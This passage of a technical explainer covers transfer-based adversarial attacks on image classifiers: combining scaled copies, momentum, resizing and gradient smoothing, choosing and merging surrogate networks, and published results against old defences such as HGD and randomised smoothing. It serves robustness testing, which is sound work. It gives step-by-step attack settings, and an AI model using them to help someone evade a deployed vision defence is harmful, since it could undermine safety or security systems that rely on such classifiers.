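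Testers should check that the surrogate is not in training mode. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* found that replacing the stored normalisation statistics with those of a validation batch raised accuracy under an iterative attack from 7% to 69%. A surrogate left in training mode can therefore behave very differently, and it would also normalise each scaled copy separately.

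### Fading to grey or to black

Dividing pixel values by two has a different effect depending on how the program stores them. If they run from 0 to 1, zero is black and the copies darken. If they run from −1 to 1, zero is mid-grey and the copies fade towards grey. Here are the results for two pixels with original values of 40 and 200, converted back to the 0 to 255 scale:

| Factor | Stored from 0 to 1 | Stored from −1 to 1 |
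|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 and 200 | 40 and 200 |
| 1/2 | 20 and 100 | 84 and 164 |
| 1/4 | 10 and 50 | 106 and 146 |
| 1/8 | 5 and 25 | 117 and 137 |
| 1/16 | 2.5 and 12.5 | 122 and 132 |

In both columns, the difference between the two pixels shrinks from 160 to 10, so contrast falls by the same amount. The only difference between the columns is that the left-hand copies are darker overall.

The code that Lin and colleagues released almost certainly fades images to grey, because they wrote it for TensorFlow's Inception networks, which take pixel values from −1 to 1. Torchattacks and the THU-ML code both require values from 0 to 1, so their copies darken to black. Both libraries use the printed formula, x/2ⁱ, but run a different attack from the original.

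The darkness may matter because most networks adjust their input before the first layer. A common adjustment in PyTorch subtracts 0.485 from the red channel and divides by 0.229. Mid-grey then becomes about 0.07, close to the average of the training pictures, while black becomes −2.1, the lowest value possible. It is unclear which version transfers better. Lin and colleagues' loss test presumably used the same storage as their attack. If so, it shows that networks tolerate low contrast, but not that they tolerate darkness. Wang, Ying and colleagues used values from 0 to 1, and their experiments favoured a lower bound of 0.1, which is some evidence that moderate darkening is harmless too.

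*Improving Adversarial Transferability by Stable Diffusion* (2023) describes a later attack, PAM, that treats SIM's copies as points on a straight path to a baseline image and averages over several paths with different baselines. Black and grey are two possible baselines, and SIM's users normally choose between them by accident.

To reproduce the original attack in a library that stores values from 0 to 1, a tester can replace x/2ⁱ with

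$$0.5 + \frac{x - 0.5}{2^i}$$

Saving the fifth copy as a picture shows which version a program uses. Printing the surrogate's average loss on each of the five copies of some clean images is also a useful check. If the loss on the last one or two copies is far higher than on the original, the method's premise fails for that surrogate, and using fewer copies or setting a minimum scale factor may work better.

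### Settings that don't add up

Lin and colleagues give a budget of 16, 16 iterations and a step size of 1.6. Their algorithm, however, sets the step size to the budget divided by the number of iterations, which would be 1. With a step size of 1.6, a pixel value can reach the limit after ten steps in one direction, and clipping then prevents it from going further. The formula would give 1.6 for ten iterations, the combination that Wang and colleagues describe as common practice in their benchmark.

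The discrepancy leaves three possible attacks: ten steps of 1.6, sixteen steps of 1, or sixteen steps of 1.6. The first needs 50 gradients per image and the other two need 80. In the third, values that reach the limit early still have six steps to move back from it. The effect on the success rate is probably small compared with the gain from scaling, but it could easily explain a difference of a few points between the published figures and a reproduction.

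## Combining the methods and choosing surrogate models

Momentum, random resizing, gradient smoothing and scaled copies change different parts of the attack loop, so an attacker can combine all four. Lin and colleagues call this combination SI-NI-TI-DIM. An attacker can also run it on several surrogate models together, and the choice of surrogates can matter as much as the choice of methods.

### One step of SI-NI-TI-DIM

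The attack starts from the original image with an empty running total, a₀ = 0. Each step then has nine operations:

1. Look ahead: compute the point z = xₜ + α · μ · aₜ.
2. Scale: make five copies of z, with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.
3. Resize and pad: with probability p, resize each copy at random and pad it with zeros.
4. Average: compute the loss gradient for each copy, map it back to the original pixels, and average the five.
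5. Convolve: smooth the average with the kernel W.
6. Normalise: divide the result by the sum of its absolute values.
7. Accumulate: multiply the old total by μ and add the new gradient.
8. Step: move every pixel value by α along the sign of the total.
9. Clip: keep every value within the budget and between 0 and 255.

Leaving out the third operation gives SI-NI-TIM, and leaving out the fifth gives SI-NI-DIM.

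### Why the order matters

Resizing and zero padding are linear, so scaling the pixel values before or after them gives the same image. But each scaled copy needs its own random draw. If an attacker resizes the image once and then scales it, all five copies share one draw per step. At p = 0.5, all five then keep their original size in half the steps, compared with 1 step in 32 when each copy has its own draw.

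The attacker should average the gradients before normalising them. Normalising each copy's gradient separately would cancel the factor of 1/2ⁱ from the chain rule and give the darkest copies much more weight.

Smoothing has to come before accumulation. If a program smooths the accumulated total at every step, a ten-step attack blurs the first gradient ten times, which is equivalent to one Gaussian blur about 3.2 times as wide (the square root of 10).

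The attacker also has to smooth the gradient before taking its sign. In the earlier example with gradients of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, an attacker who smooths first brightens the middle pixel. Taking signs first gives +1, −1 and +1, which the kernel (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) averages to 0, so the middle pixel doesn't change.

Clipping comes last because only the final image has to stay within the budget. The look-ahead point can lie outside the budget because the attacker never submits it.

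### Usual settings

| Setting | Usual value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 16 | Dong and colleagues |
| Steps | 10 steps of 1.6 | Dong and colleagues |
| Momentum decay μ | 1.0 | Dong and colleagues |
| Resizing probability p | 0.5 | Xie and colleagues |
| Resizing and padding | 299 to 329 pixels, padded to 330 | Xie and colleagues |
| Scaled copies | 5 | Lin and colleagues |
| Kernel, undefended targets | 7 × 7 Gaussian | Dong, Pang and colleagues |
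| Kernel, defended targets | 15 × 15 Gaussian | Dong, Pang and colleagues |

Lin and colleagues used the 7 × 7 kernel for every target, including the defended ones. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, their version of TI-DIM (smoothing, resizing and momentum) fooled the defended network Inc-v3ens3 on 38.6% of images. Dong, Pang and colleagues got 46.9% with a 15 × 15 kernel and a higher resizing probability. The published results for SI-NI-TI-DIM may therefore understate its effectiveness against defended models, so a tester should try the 15 × 15 kernel too.

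### What a run costs

The number of gradient computations per image is the number of steps times the number of copies times the number of surrogates. Ten steps, five copies and four surrogates require 200, whereas ten steps of MI-FGSM on one surrogate require 10. Smoothing adds only ten convolutions, which take little compute. With the 16 steps that Lin and colleagues give, the total rises to 320.

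The count is only a rough guide to running time, because networks differ in size. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed ten-step MI-FGSM on 1,000 images. It took 1.8 minutes with four ResNets as surrogates and 6.4 minutes with four dual path networks, which are larger. Using five scaled copies of each image would raise those times to roughly 9 and 32 minutes on the same hardware, so running time is seldom a good reason to test a defence with a weaker attack.

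### What each part contributes

Lin and colleagues ran several combinations with Inception-v3 as the only surrogate:

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inc-v3ens3 (defended) |
|---|---|---|
| TIM | 47.8% | 24.0% |
| DIM | 67.7% | 20.5% |
| TI-DIM | 66.1% | 38.6% |
| SI-NI-TIM | 77.2% | 51.8% |
| SI-NI-DIM | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| SI-NI-TI-DIM | 85.5% | 61.5% |

Adding SI-NI to TI-DIM raised the attack success rate by 19.4 percentage points against Inception-v4 and by 22.9 against Inc-v3ens3. Across the four surrogates, the gain was 11.5 to 22.6 points against undefended targets and 17.7 to 27.9 against the three networks with ensemble adversarial training. Inception-ResNet-v2 was the best single surrogate against those three networks, with success rates of 63.7% to 74.0%.

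In the table, removing the smoothing from the full attack lowers its success rate on the defended network by 24.6 points, and removing the resizing lowers it by 9.7. On Inception-v4, removing the smoothing lowers it by only 0.8 points.

Some of the gain may come from the extra gradients, as with SI-NI-FGSM. SI-NI-TI-DIM also makes five random draws per step, and these figures don't measure how much TI-DIM would gain from doing the same.

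### Three ways to merge surrogates

An image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one. To attack K surrogates together, the attacker has to merge their outputs into one loss. A network first computes a score for each label, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Dong and colleagues compared merging at three points, with weights wₖ that add up to 1:

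- Logits: average the logits, l = Σ wₖlₖ, and compute one loss from the result.
- Predictions: average the probabilities, p = Σ wₖpₖ, and compute one loss from the result.
- Losses: compute each surrogate's loss separately and average them, J = Σ wₖJₖ.

They held out each of four undefended networks in turn and attacked the other three together, with equal weights and a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives MI-FGSM's success rates on the held-out network. The last column gives its best rate on that network when only one of the other three was attacked.

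| Held-out network | Logits | Predictions | Losses | Best single surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 69.8% |
| Inception-v4 | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 62.1% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% | 54.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% | 50.6% |

Merging logits worked best every time, and even the worst way of merging beat the best single surrogate by more than ten points. Merging logits also worked best with FGSM and I-FGSM.

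Dong and colleagues attribute this to logits keeping fine detail about each network's output. There may be another reason, which can be illustrated with a made-up case. There are only two labels, and surrogate A still gives the correct one a probability of 99.8%, while surrogate B, already fooled, gives it 11.9%. The table shows how much of the merged gradient comes from each surrogate if their logits are equally sensitive to the image.

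| Merging | A (not yet fooled) | B (already fooled) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 50% | 50% |
| Predictions | 2% | 98% |
| Losses | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The usual loss has a very small gradient when a network is confident and right, as A is here. Averaging the losses therefore makes the step depend almost entirely on B, which the attack already fools. If the logits are averaged instead, the step still works against A.

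However, logits from different models have no common scale, so a surrogate with unusually large logits can dominate the average. A tester should check the success rate on each surrogate separately, because an attack can have a high success rate on the merged output while hardly affecting one of the surrogates.

Surrogates are usually weighted equally. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues call equal weights suboptimal and recommend methods that adapt the weights or regularise the gradients, but their own results give little support for this recommendation. Plain averaging over four convolutional surrogates scored 66.8% over thirteen models, including the surrogates, while the four recommended methods scored between 59.7% and 67.1%. Yang and colleagues found a larger gain with one of the four, SVRE, which reduces the variance between the surrogates' gradients. It raised MI-FGSM's average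 from 72.6% to 79.8%.

### Held-out tests on ensemble-trained networks

Dong and colleagues repeated the test with seven networks, including the three with ensemble adversarial training. They held out one of those three and attacked the other six together. Xie and colleagues later ran the same kind of test with and without DIM.

| Held-out network | MI-FGSM, Dong and colleagues | MI-FGSM, Xie and colleagues | DIM with momentum, Xie and colleagues |
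|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | 37.6% | 22.8% | 44.6% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 40.3% | 26.1% | 44.5% |
| IncRes-v2ens | 23.3% | 15.8% | 39.4% |

DIM adds 18 to 24 points within Xie and colleagues' own test. Comparing the first column with the last makes the gain look like only 4 to 16 points, because their MI-FGSM did much worse than Dong and colleagues'. The budget was 16 grey levels for Dong and colleagues and 15 for Xie and colleagues, but that difference probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The step sizes and the images also differed.

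These tests are easier than they look, because two of the six surrogates had the same kind of training as the target. When Inc-v3ens4 was the target, the surrogates included Inc-v3ens3, which also has the same architecture. But defended surrogates aren't necessary for a high success rate. Lin and colleagues used only four undefended networks, and their SI-NI-TI-DIM fooled Inc-v3ens3 on 96.0% of images, compared with 74.0% from the best single surrogate.

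### Keeping the target out of the surrogates

If the target is among the surrogates, the test is partly white-box. The competition-style test by Xie and colleagues shows how much this can distort an average. Three of its six targets were also surrogates. Averaging the two groups separately gives:

| Attack | Targets that were surrogates | Other targets | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 97.1% | 35.7% | 66.4% |
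| DIM with momentum | 94.5% | 51.4% | 73.0% |

The overlap raised both averages and hid most of the difference between the attacks. DIM led by 6.6 points overall but by 15.7 points on the targets the attack had never used.

A surrogate can also partly overlap with the target. Many defences put a denoiser or another filter in front of a public classifier, and a tester may happen to choose that classifier as a surrogate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, use the same classifier on purpose, so that only the filter differs between surrogate and target. This is a reasonable way to study filters, but testers who do this should report that the classifier is shared.

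### Variety

Yang and colleagues used MI-FGSM to compare sets of four surrogates from a single family with a mixed set. Two of their eight targets, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, were also surrogates in the VGG and DenseNet sets, so the last column omits those targets.

| Four surrogates | All eight targets | Without VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| ResNet | 73.3% | 65.6% |
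| Dual path | 73.0% | 67.4% |
| DenseNet | 76.5% | 69.9% |
| One from each family | 78.5% | 71.9% |

The mixed set did best, beating four DenseNets by only 2 points and four VGG networks by nearly 17. A tester rarely knows beforehand which family will transfer well to a given target, so mixing families is useful mainly because it avoids a bad choice.

Mixing convolutional networks with vision transformers probably matters more. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) reports that attacks using only convolutional surrogates transferred poorly to transformers, while attacks using transformer surrogates still transferred well to convolutional networks. When convolutional networks outnumbered transformers in a set, they also dominated the merged gradient. Adding convolutional surrogates still helps to some extent. In the benchmark by Wang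 and colleagues, going from one to four raised MI-FGSM's success rate on the transformer ViT from 14.5% to 32.2%, and on Swin from 28.1% to 65.3%.

A surrogate's training matters as well as its architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that transfer can be weak between an ordinary and a robust version of the same architecture, and stronger between robust networks with different architectures. Attacks made with ordinarily trained surrogates may therefore work poorly against an adversarially trained target, even if the surrogates' architectures vary.

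Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, give a theoretical argument for using varied surrogates. If networks are drawn at random from some distribution, the average squared-error loss that an adversarial example causes is exactly the loss of the networks' average prediction plus the variance of their predictions. They recommend using many diverse surrogates, and less complex ones if the attack overfits. However, the theory assumes that the target comes from the same distribution as the surrogates. A defended network usually doesn't, so the result gives no guarantee for the case that a tester cares about most.

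### How many surrogates

Attacks transfer better with more surrogates, even beyond the usual three or four. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* found that using four surrogates instead of two improved the average success rate by around 20%. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) increased the number from four to six to eight, and every attack it tested improved. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports success rates of 80.5% to 81.4% on unseen models for attacks with one surrogate, and 92.3% for an attack that combined several.

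Yang and colleagues used up to twenty surrogates with MI-FGSM. They also tried a version that reduces computation by drawing a few of the twenty at random at each step. The averages cover eight targets: two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defences.

| Surrogates at each step | Gradients per image | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4 | 40 | 72.6% |
| 2 of 20, with no repeats | 20 | 85.5% |
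| 4 of 20, drawn at random | 40 | 88.4% |
| All 20 | 200 | 93.2% |

Changing the surrogates from step to step gave most of the benefit of using all twenty, with a fraction of the computation. Even using two per step outperformed a fixed set of four, while needing half as much computation. With four per step, attack success rose quickly as the pool grew from 4 to 20 surrogates, then more slowly up to 40.

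Using all twenty surrogates takes the same 200 gradient computations as SI-NI-TI-DIM with four. On two ensemble-trained networks, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens, plain MI-FGSM with twenty surrogates had success rates of 97.2% and 95.2%. Lin and colleagues reached 94.3% and 90.3% with SI-NI-TI-DIM and four surrogates. The papers used different images, so the order could easily reverse, but extra surrogates are a serious alternative to extra copies of each image.

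In Yang and colleagues' tests with a fixed set of four surrogates, DIM scored 86.5%, but SIM scored only 74.9%, barely more than MI-FGSM and the same as NI-FGSM. This is hard to explain, because adding scaled copies and the look-ahead to DIM gained more than 20 points against defended networks in Lin and colleagues' tests, even with four surrogates. Scaled copies may add little once the surrogates are varied, or the two programs may differ.

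*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used up to 64 surrogates, mostly for targeted attacks at a budget of 8. Each doubling of the number of surrogates added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, though this can't continue past 100%. With few surrogates, the result depended heavily on the ones drawn, which is a good reason for testers to list theirs by name.

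Liu, Chen and colleagues found this regular growth only with attacks that reduce conflict between the surrogates' gradients. MI-FGSM also improved as surrogates were added, but by less. They say that the gradients cancel out, which shrinks their average towards zero. A smaller average alone shouldn't weaken MI-FGSM, because it normalises the gradient and uses only the sign of the accumulated total. The problem is more likely that mostly noise remains after the gradients cancel. It may also be smaller for untargeted attacks, since MI-FGSM did well with twenty surrogates in Yang and colleagues' tests.

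For most tests of a defence, a pool of ten to twenty public networks, including several transformers, is reasonable, and the attack can use two to four of them at each step.

### Checks before testing a defence

A low success rate is little evidence that a defence works if the attack has a bug. A tester should check the following before running the attack on the defended model.

The tester should keep only images that every surrogate and target classifies correctly before modification, as Dong and colleagues did and as Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend. An untargeted attack counts any wrong label as a success, so mismatched label numbers or wrong preprocessing can look like a perfect attack. With a perturbation budget of zero, the success rate on these images must be 0%.

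The attack should fool each surrogate almost every time. In Lin and colleagues' single-surrogate tests, SI-NI-TI-DIM fooled its surrogate on 99.0% to 99.6% of images. A much lower rate usually means there is a mistake, such as a step size in the wrong units or a gradient with the wrong sign. DIM with several surrogates is a partial exception, as it fooled the merged network on only 89.3% to 94.9% of images in Xie and colleagues' tests with six surrogates. A lower resizing probability, more steps or a smaller step size raises this rate.

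**An undefended target.** The attack should also do well on an ordinary network outside the surrogate set, ideally the undefended version of the model under test. These published rates give an idea of what to expect at a budget of 16:

| Attack | Surrogates | Undefended target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 57.9% |
| MI-FGSM, Dong and colleagues | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 48.8% |
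| SI-NI-TI-DIM, Lin and colleagues | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 85.5% |
| MI-FGSM, Dong and colleagues | Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2, ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | 87.9% |

If the attack fools the surrogate but falls far short of these rates on a comparable target, momentum or another addition is probably switched off, leaving something close to I-FGSM.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that at a budget of 16, an untargeted attack may succeed merely by degrading the picture. A high success rate on the undefended target is therefore not conclusive. As a control, the tester can move every pixel value up or down by 16 at random and submit the result to the same target. If this noise fools the target nearly as often as the attack does, the tester needs a smaller budget.

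## Results against the defences of 2017 to 2019

Between 2017 and 2019, several groups published defences for ImageNet classifiers and reported that the defences resisted transferred adversarial examples. Transfer attacks became the usual way to check such claims, partly because they need no gradient from the defence. These gradients can be hard to use, since the rounding in JPEG compression blocks them and random layers change them on every run. A transfer attack only requires the defence to classify finished images, so a tester can compute one batch and try it on any number of defences.

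### Ensemble adversarial training

Adversarial training on ImageNet relied on single-step attacks at the time, because iterative ones took too much computation. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed why this can fail. A network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by making the loss curve so sharply around each image that a single gradient step points in a useless direction. An Inception-v3 trained this way had apparently learned to do the latter. White-box attacks are normally stronger than transferred ones, but single-step examples computed on the network itself gave an error rate of 26.6%, while examples computed on the undefended Inception-v4 gave 36.3%.

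Ensemble adversarial training avoids this because the network can't weaken other networks' examples by distorting its own gradient. (The 3 and 4 in Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4 count the networks that supply examples, including the one in training.)

Tramèr and colleagues also derived a bound on the error that a future black-box attack can cause. The bound applies only if that attack is not "much stronger" on average than attacks from the fixed networks, and attacks soon became much stronger. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Lin and colleagues fooled Inc-v3ens3 on 10.5% of images with FGSM and on three times as many with SI-NI-FGSM.

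### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a public contest between attacks and defences for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference (now NeurIPS). Kurakin and colleagues explain in the organisers' report that a researcher testing a new defence may pick the wrong attack, so the organisers wanted independent teams to attack each other's work.

The organisers collected 5,000 new images, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier, checked the labels by hand and kept the images secret until the final round. They split the images into batches of 100 and randomly chose a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 for each batch. Every attack had 500 seconds per batch. The organisers then clipped the attacked images to the budget and ran every defence on them.

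Teams entered 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. Entries that crashed or ran out of time didn't count towards their opponents' scores. The published totals imply that 145 attacks and 105 defences counted.

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won both attack tracks with MI-FGSM. Its untargeted entry fooled the defences on 78.2% of images on average, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM baseline. This was not purely a transfer result, because the eight surrogates included all three ensemble-trained networks, which were public. Tramèr and colleagues say that most of the top defences in the final round built on the one they had released. The team saw no targeted transfer in its own tests, so its targeted entry attacked several commonly used networks. It produced the chosen label 40.2% of the time.

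The runner-up in the untargeted track, Sangxia Huang, averaged gradients over randomly distorted copies of the image, an idea close to DIM. Huang's entry finished half a point behind MI-FGSM on average, but its lowest success rate against any one defence was much higher, at 34.1% compared with 13.6%. MI-FGSM's lowest rate was almost certainly against HGD, the denoiser entered by the same team, because Xie and colleagues quote an official rate of 13.6% for that pairing.

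The defences' average accuracy hid large weaknesses:

| Defence | Final rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against the most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Anil Thomas's entry | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| Median filter | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Rafael Moraes's entry | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| IncRes-v2ens (baseline) | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

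One attack in the contest fooled the winning defence on 88.2% of images. Ranking the top four defences by their worst result would reverse their order. The averages are high partly because many of the attacks were weak or targeted, and targeted attacks rarely transfer. The baseline's result was 1.9% because its parameters were public, so any attacker could compute its gradients.

The fourth-placed defence put a 2 × 2 median filter in front of adversarially trained networks. Its developer, Yerkebulan Berdibekov, noted that some competitors had produced smoothed adversarial examples that fooled such filters up to 50–60% of the time. These examples predated the paper on TI by well over a year.

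### How the three best defences worked

HGD stands for high-level representation guided denoiser. It is a neural network that estimates the perturbation and subtracts it before the image reaches the classifier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained a denoiser to bring each pixel close to its clean value. It removed much of the noise, but the classifier's layers amplified what was left. They then trained the denoiser to make the classifier respond as it would to the clean image:

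$$\hat{x} = x^{adv} - D(x^{adv}), \qquad L = \|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\|_1$$

Here D(x_adv) is the estimated perturbation and f is the output of one of the classifier's last layers. Training changes only the denoiser. The denoised images differed more from the clean images, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial images did. HGD therefore works partly by adding a helpful perturbation of its own.

Liao and colleagues trained HGD on 210,000 images made with FGSM and I-FGSM, then tested it on the same two kinds of attack, computed on Inception-v4. At a budget of 16, its accuracy was 72.2%, close to the 76.2% on clean images. Accuracy was 62.0% for an ensemble-trained Inception-v3 and 41.0% for an undefended one. FGSM and I-FGSM transfer poorly, so this was a mild test and doesn't establish near-immunity to transferred examples. For their competition entry, the team trained on 14 kinds of attack, mostly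 iterative attacks on several networks at once, and averaged the logits of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser.

HGD's published "white-box" results came from attacks on the classifier alone, without the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked HGD with full access and reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of only 4. HGD's main remaining robustness claim was then its resistance to transferred examples. Kurakin and colleagues similarly described denoising in general as a failure in the white-box case but potentially effective in practice against black-box attacks.

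The second-placed entry, from Xie and colleagues, put random resizing and padding in front of IncRes-v2ens. They expected the network's adversarial training to handle single-step attacks and the random layers to handle iterative ones. For each image, the entry averaged the predictions for 30 random versions, each with an even chance of being mirrored. It scored 92.4%, while the organisers' baseline, the same network without the random layers, scored 77.3%, so the layers and the averaging together added 15.1 percentage points.

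Anil Thomas's third-placed entry, which later papers call NIPS-r3, applied a series of transformations that included JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming.

### The 73.0% average, defence by defence

Xie and colleagues rebuilt these three defences to test DIM and imitated the competition's procedure, including its random budgets. The other three targets behind their 73.0% average were also surrogates. These are the rates for the three real defences:

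| Attack | HGD | Random resizing and padding | NIPS-r3 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 14.0% | 35.6% | 30.9% | 26.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.9% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 35.7% |
| DIM | 22.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| DIM with momentum | 20.0% | 69.8% | 64.4% | 51.4% |

DIM with momentum had the highest average success rate, but it fooled HGD on only one image in five. Momentum made almost no difference to I-FGSM's success against HGD and slightly reduced DIM's.

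The 69.8% success rate against random resizing and padding probably overstates how well the attack transfers. The classifier inside that defence, IncRes-v2ens, was one of the eight surrogates, and DIM uses nearly the same random transformation as the defence. The attacker therefore had access to almost every part of the defence except the random draws made at test time.

HGD also contained public networks used as surrogates, including IncRes-v2ens, yet it stopped about 80% of the attacks. Most of that resistance must have come from the denoisers, perhaps helped by averaging four classifiers.

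### 82% over eight defences

In 2019, *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* tested these three defences and five others using only undefended surrogates. Dong, Pang and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152 together, with a perturbation budget of 16 throughout. DIM almost certainly includes momentum here, as in their single-surrogate tests.

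| Defence | MI-FGSM | DIM | DIM with TI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | 50.5% | 66.0% | 84.8% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 48.3% | 63.3% | 82.7% |
| IncRes-v2ens | 32.8% | 45.9% | 78.0% |
| HGD | 38.6% | 57.7% | 82.6% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 51.7% | 81.4% |
| JPEG compression | 67.7% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| TVM | 50.1% | 64.1% | 79.8% |
| NIPS-r3 | 43.9% | 63.7% | 83.1% |
| Average | 45.6% | 61.9% | 82.0% |

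Gradient smoothing raised DIM's average success rate by 20 percentage points and nearly eliminated the differences between the defences. Under DIM without smoothing, IncRes-v2ens looked far more robust than JPEG compression, but smoothing reduced the gap from 36.6 points to 5.4. Much of the apparent ranking of these defences therefore depended on how well they resisted unsmoothed perturbations.

Smoothing raised the success rate against JPEG compression by only 0.9 points. Without smoothing, DIM already fooled that defence about as often as the smoothed attack fooled any of the eight defences.

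Against HGD, smoothing added 24.9 points. One reason may be that HGD learned to denoise from example attacks that predated TI. Liao and colleagues acknowledged that its ability depends on how representative those examples are. A denoiser trained on smoothed perturbations might have done better, at least against this attack.

The HGD figures are not comparable with those from the DIM paper, which used different surrogates and a budget of only 4 or 8 for about half the batches. DIM's 57.7% against HGD and the earlier 20.0% are both plausible for similar attacks under different test conditions.

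The test wasn't completely blind either, because Dong, Pang and colleagues had chosen the kernel size using five of the same eight defences. A real attacker without queries couldn't do that. The choice probably had little effect on the results, because the success rate had levelled off at that size.

### Above 90% with scaled copies

Lin and colleagues also used four undefended surrogates, with a 101-layer ResNet in place of ResNet-152. They attacked the three ensemble-trained networks with and without SI-NI, the combination of scaled copies and the Nesterov look-ahead. These are average success rates over the three networks:

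| Base attack | Without SI-NI | With SI-NI |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | 56.3% | 81.0% |
| TIM | 63.9% | 89.3% |
| TI-DIM | 79.6% | 93.5% |

In the first paper on momentum, Dong and colleagues fooled the same three networks on 23% to 40% of images, even though their surrogates included defended networks. About two years later, an attacker with only ordinary public networks could fool those three on more than 90% of images. Ensemble adversarial training gave very little protection against SI-NI-TI-DIM at this budget, even if it protected against FGSM.

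Lin and colleagues then tested six other defences. Three were the competition's top entries. The fourth, feature distillation, is a version of JPEG compression redesigned to remove adversarial perturbations without lowering accuracy on clean images. The fifth, ComDefend, uses neural networks, trained end to end, to compress and rebuild the image. The sixth was a classifier with randomised smoothing.

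| Defence | MI-FGSM | TI-DIM | SI-NI-TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 36.9% | 84.8% | 96.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | 29.3% | 75.3% | 91.3% |
| NIPS-r3 | 40.8% | 80.7% | 94.4% |
| Feature distillation | 51.6% | 83.5% | 95.4% |
| ComDefend | 47.5% | 79.1% | 93.3% |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.1% | 50.3% | 71.4% |
| Average | 38.9% | 75.6% | 90.3% |

Two groups tested TI-DIM on the competition's top three defences and got fairly similar results, with 82.6% and 84.8% on HGD, 81.4% and 75.3% on random resizing and padding, and 83.1% and 80.7% on NIPS-r3. They used different kernel sizes, but this seems to matter less with four surrogates than with one, since they also got almost the same result on Inc-v3ens3.

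These results refuted the claim that the defences stopped transferred examples in general, at least at a budget of 16. But the defences stayed the same after the competition ended, while attackers kept improving their methods. Nobody retrained HGD, for example, on the new perturbations. The results therefore apply to defences that are now many years old, although tests from 2026 still use some of them as targets.

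### Why 71.4% doesn't contradict the smoothing certificate

A 71.4% attack success rate against randomised smoothing is consistent with the defence's mathematical guarantee, which covers only much smaller perturbations.

Suppose the added noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most frequent label has probability p under it. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

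$$R = \sigma \cdot \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is about 1.2.

The attack's budget limits the change to each pixel value, not the L2 norm. Dong and colleagues give the conversion: if all N values change by ε, the L2 norm is ε√N. For a 299 × 299 colour image and a budget of 16/255, this is

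$$\frac{16}{255} \times \sqrt{268{,}203} \approx 32.5$$

This is about 28 times the radius in the example. Adding more noise doesn't increase the radius enough, because the defender has to estimate p from a limited number of samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is above about 0.99993. That gives a radius of 3.8σ, which is only 3.8 even when the noise is as large as the whole range of pixel values (σ = 1).

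An actual attack doesn't change every value by the full 16 grey levels, but this hardly helps the defender. If each value changed by only 5, the L2 norm would still be about 10. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the full-budget norm would fall to about 24.

The certified radius can also be converted into a pixel budget. For a 299-pixel image, and barring a small chance of sampling error, a radius of 1.2 guarantees that the label will survive any attack that changes each value by up to about 0.6 grey levels. A radius of 3.8 raises that limit to about 1.9. Only an adversarial example inside the certified radius would contradict the certificate, and Lin and colleagues tested at a budget of 16, beyond the range these radii guarantee.

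Some of the 71.4% may also be ordinary mistakes, since noise tends to lower a classifier's accuracy on clean images. These mistakes probably account for no more than about 27 points, because they would also count towards MI-FGSM's success rate on the same classifier, which was 27.1%.

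## How the four methods compare with newer transfer attacks

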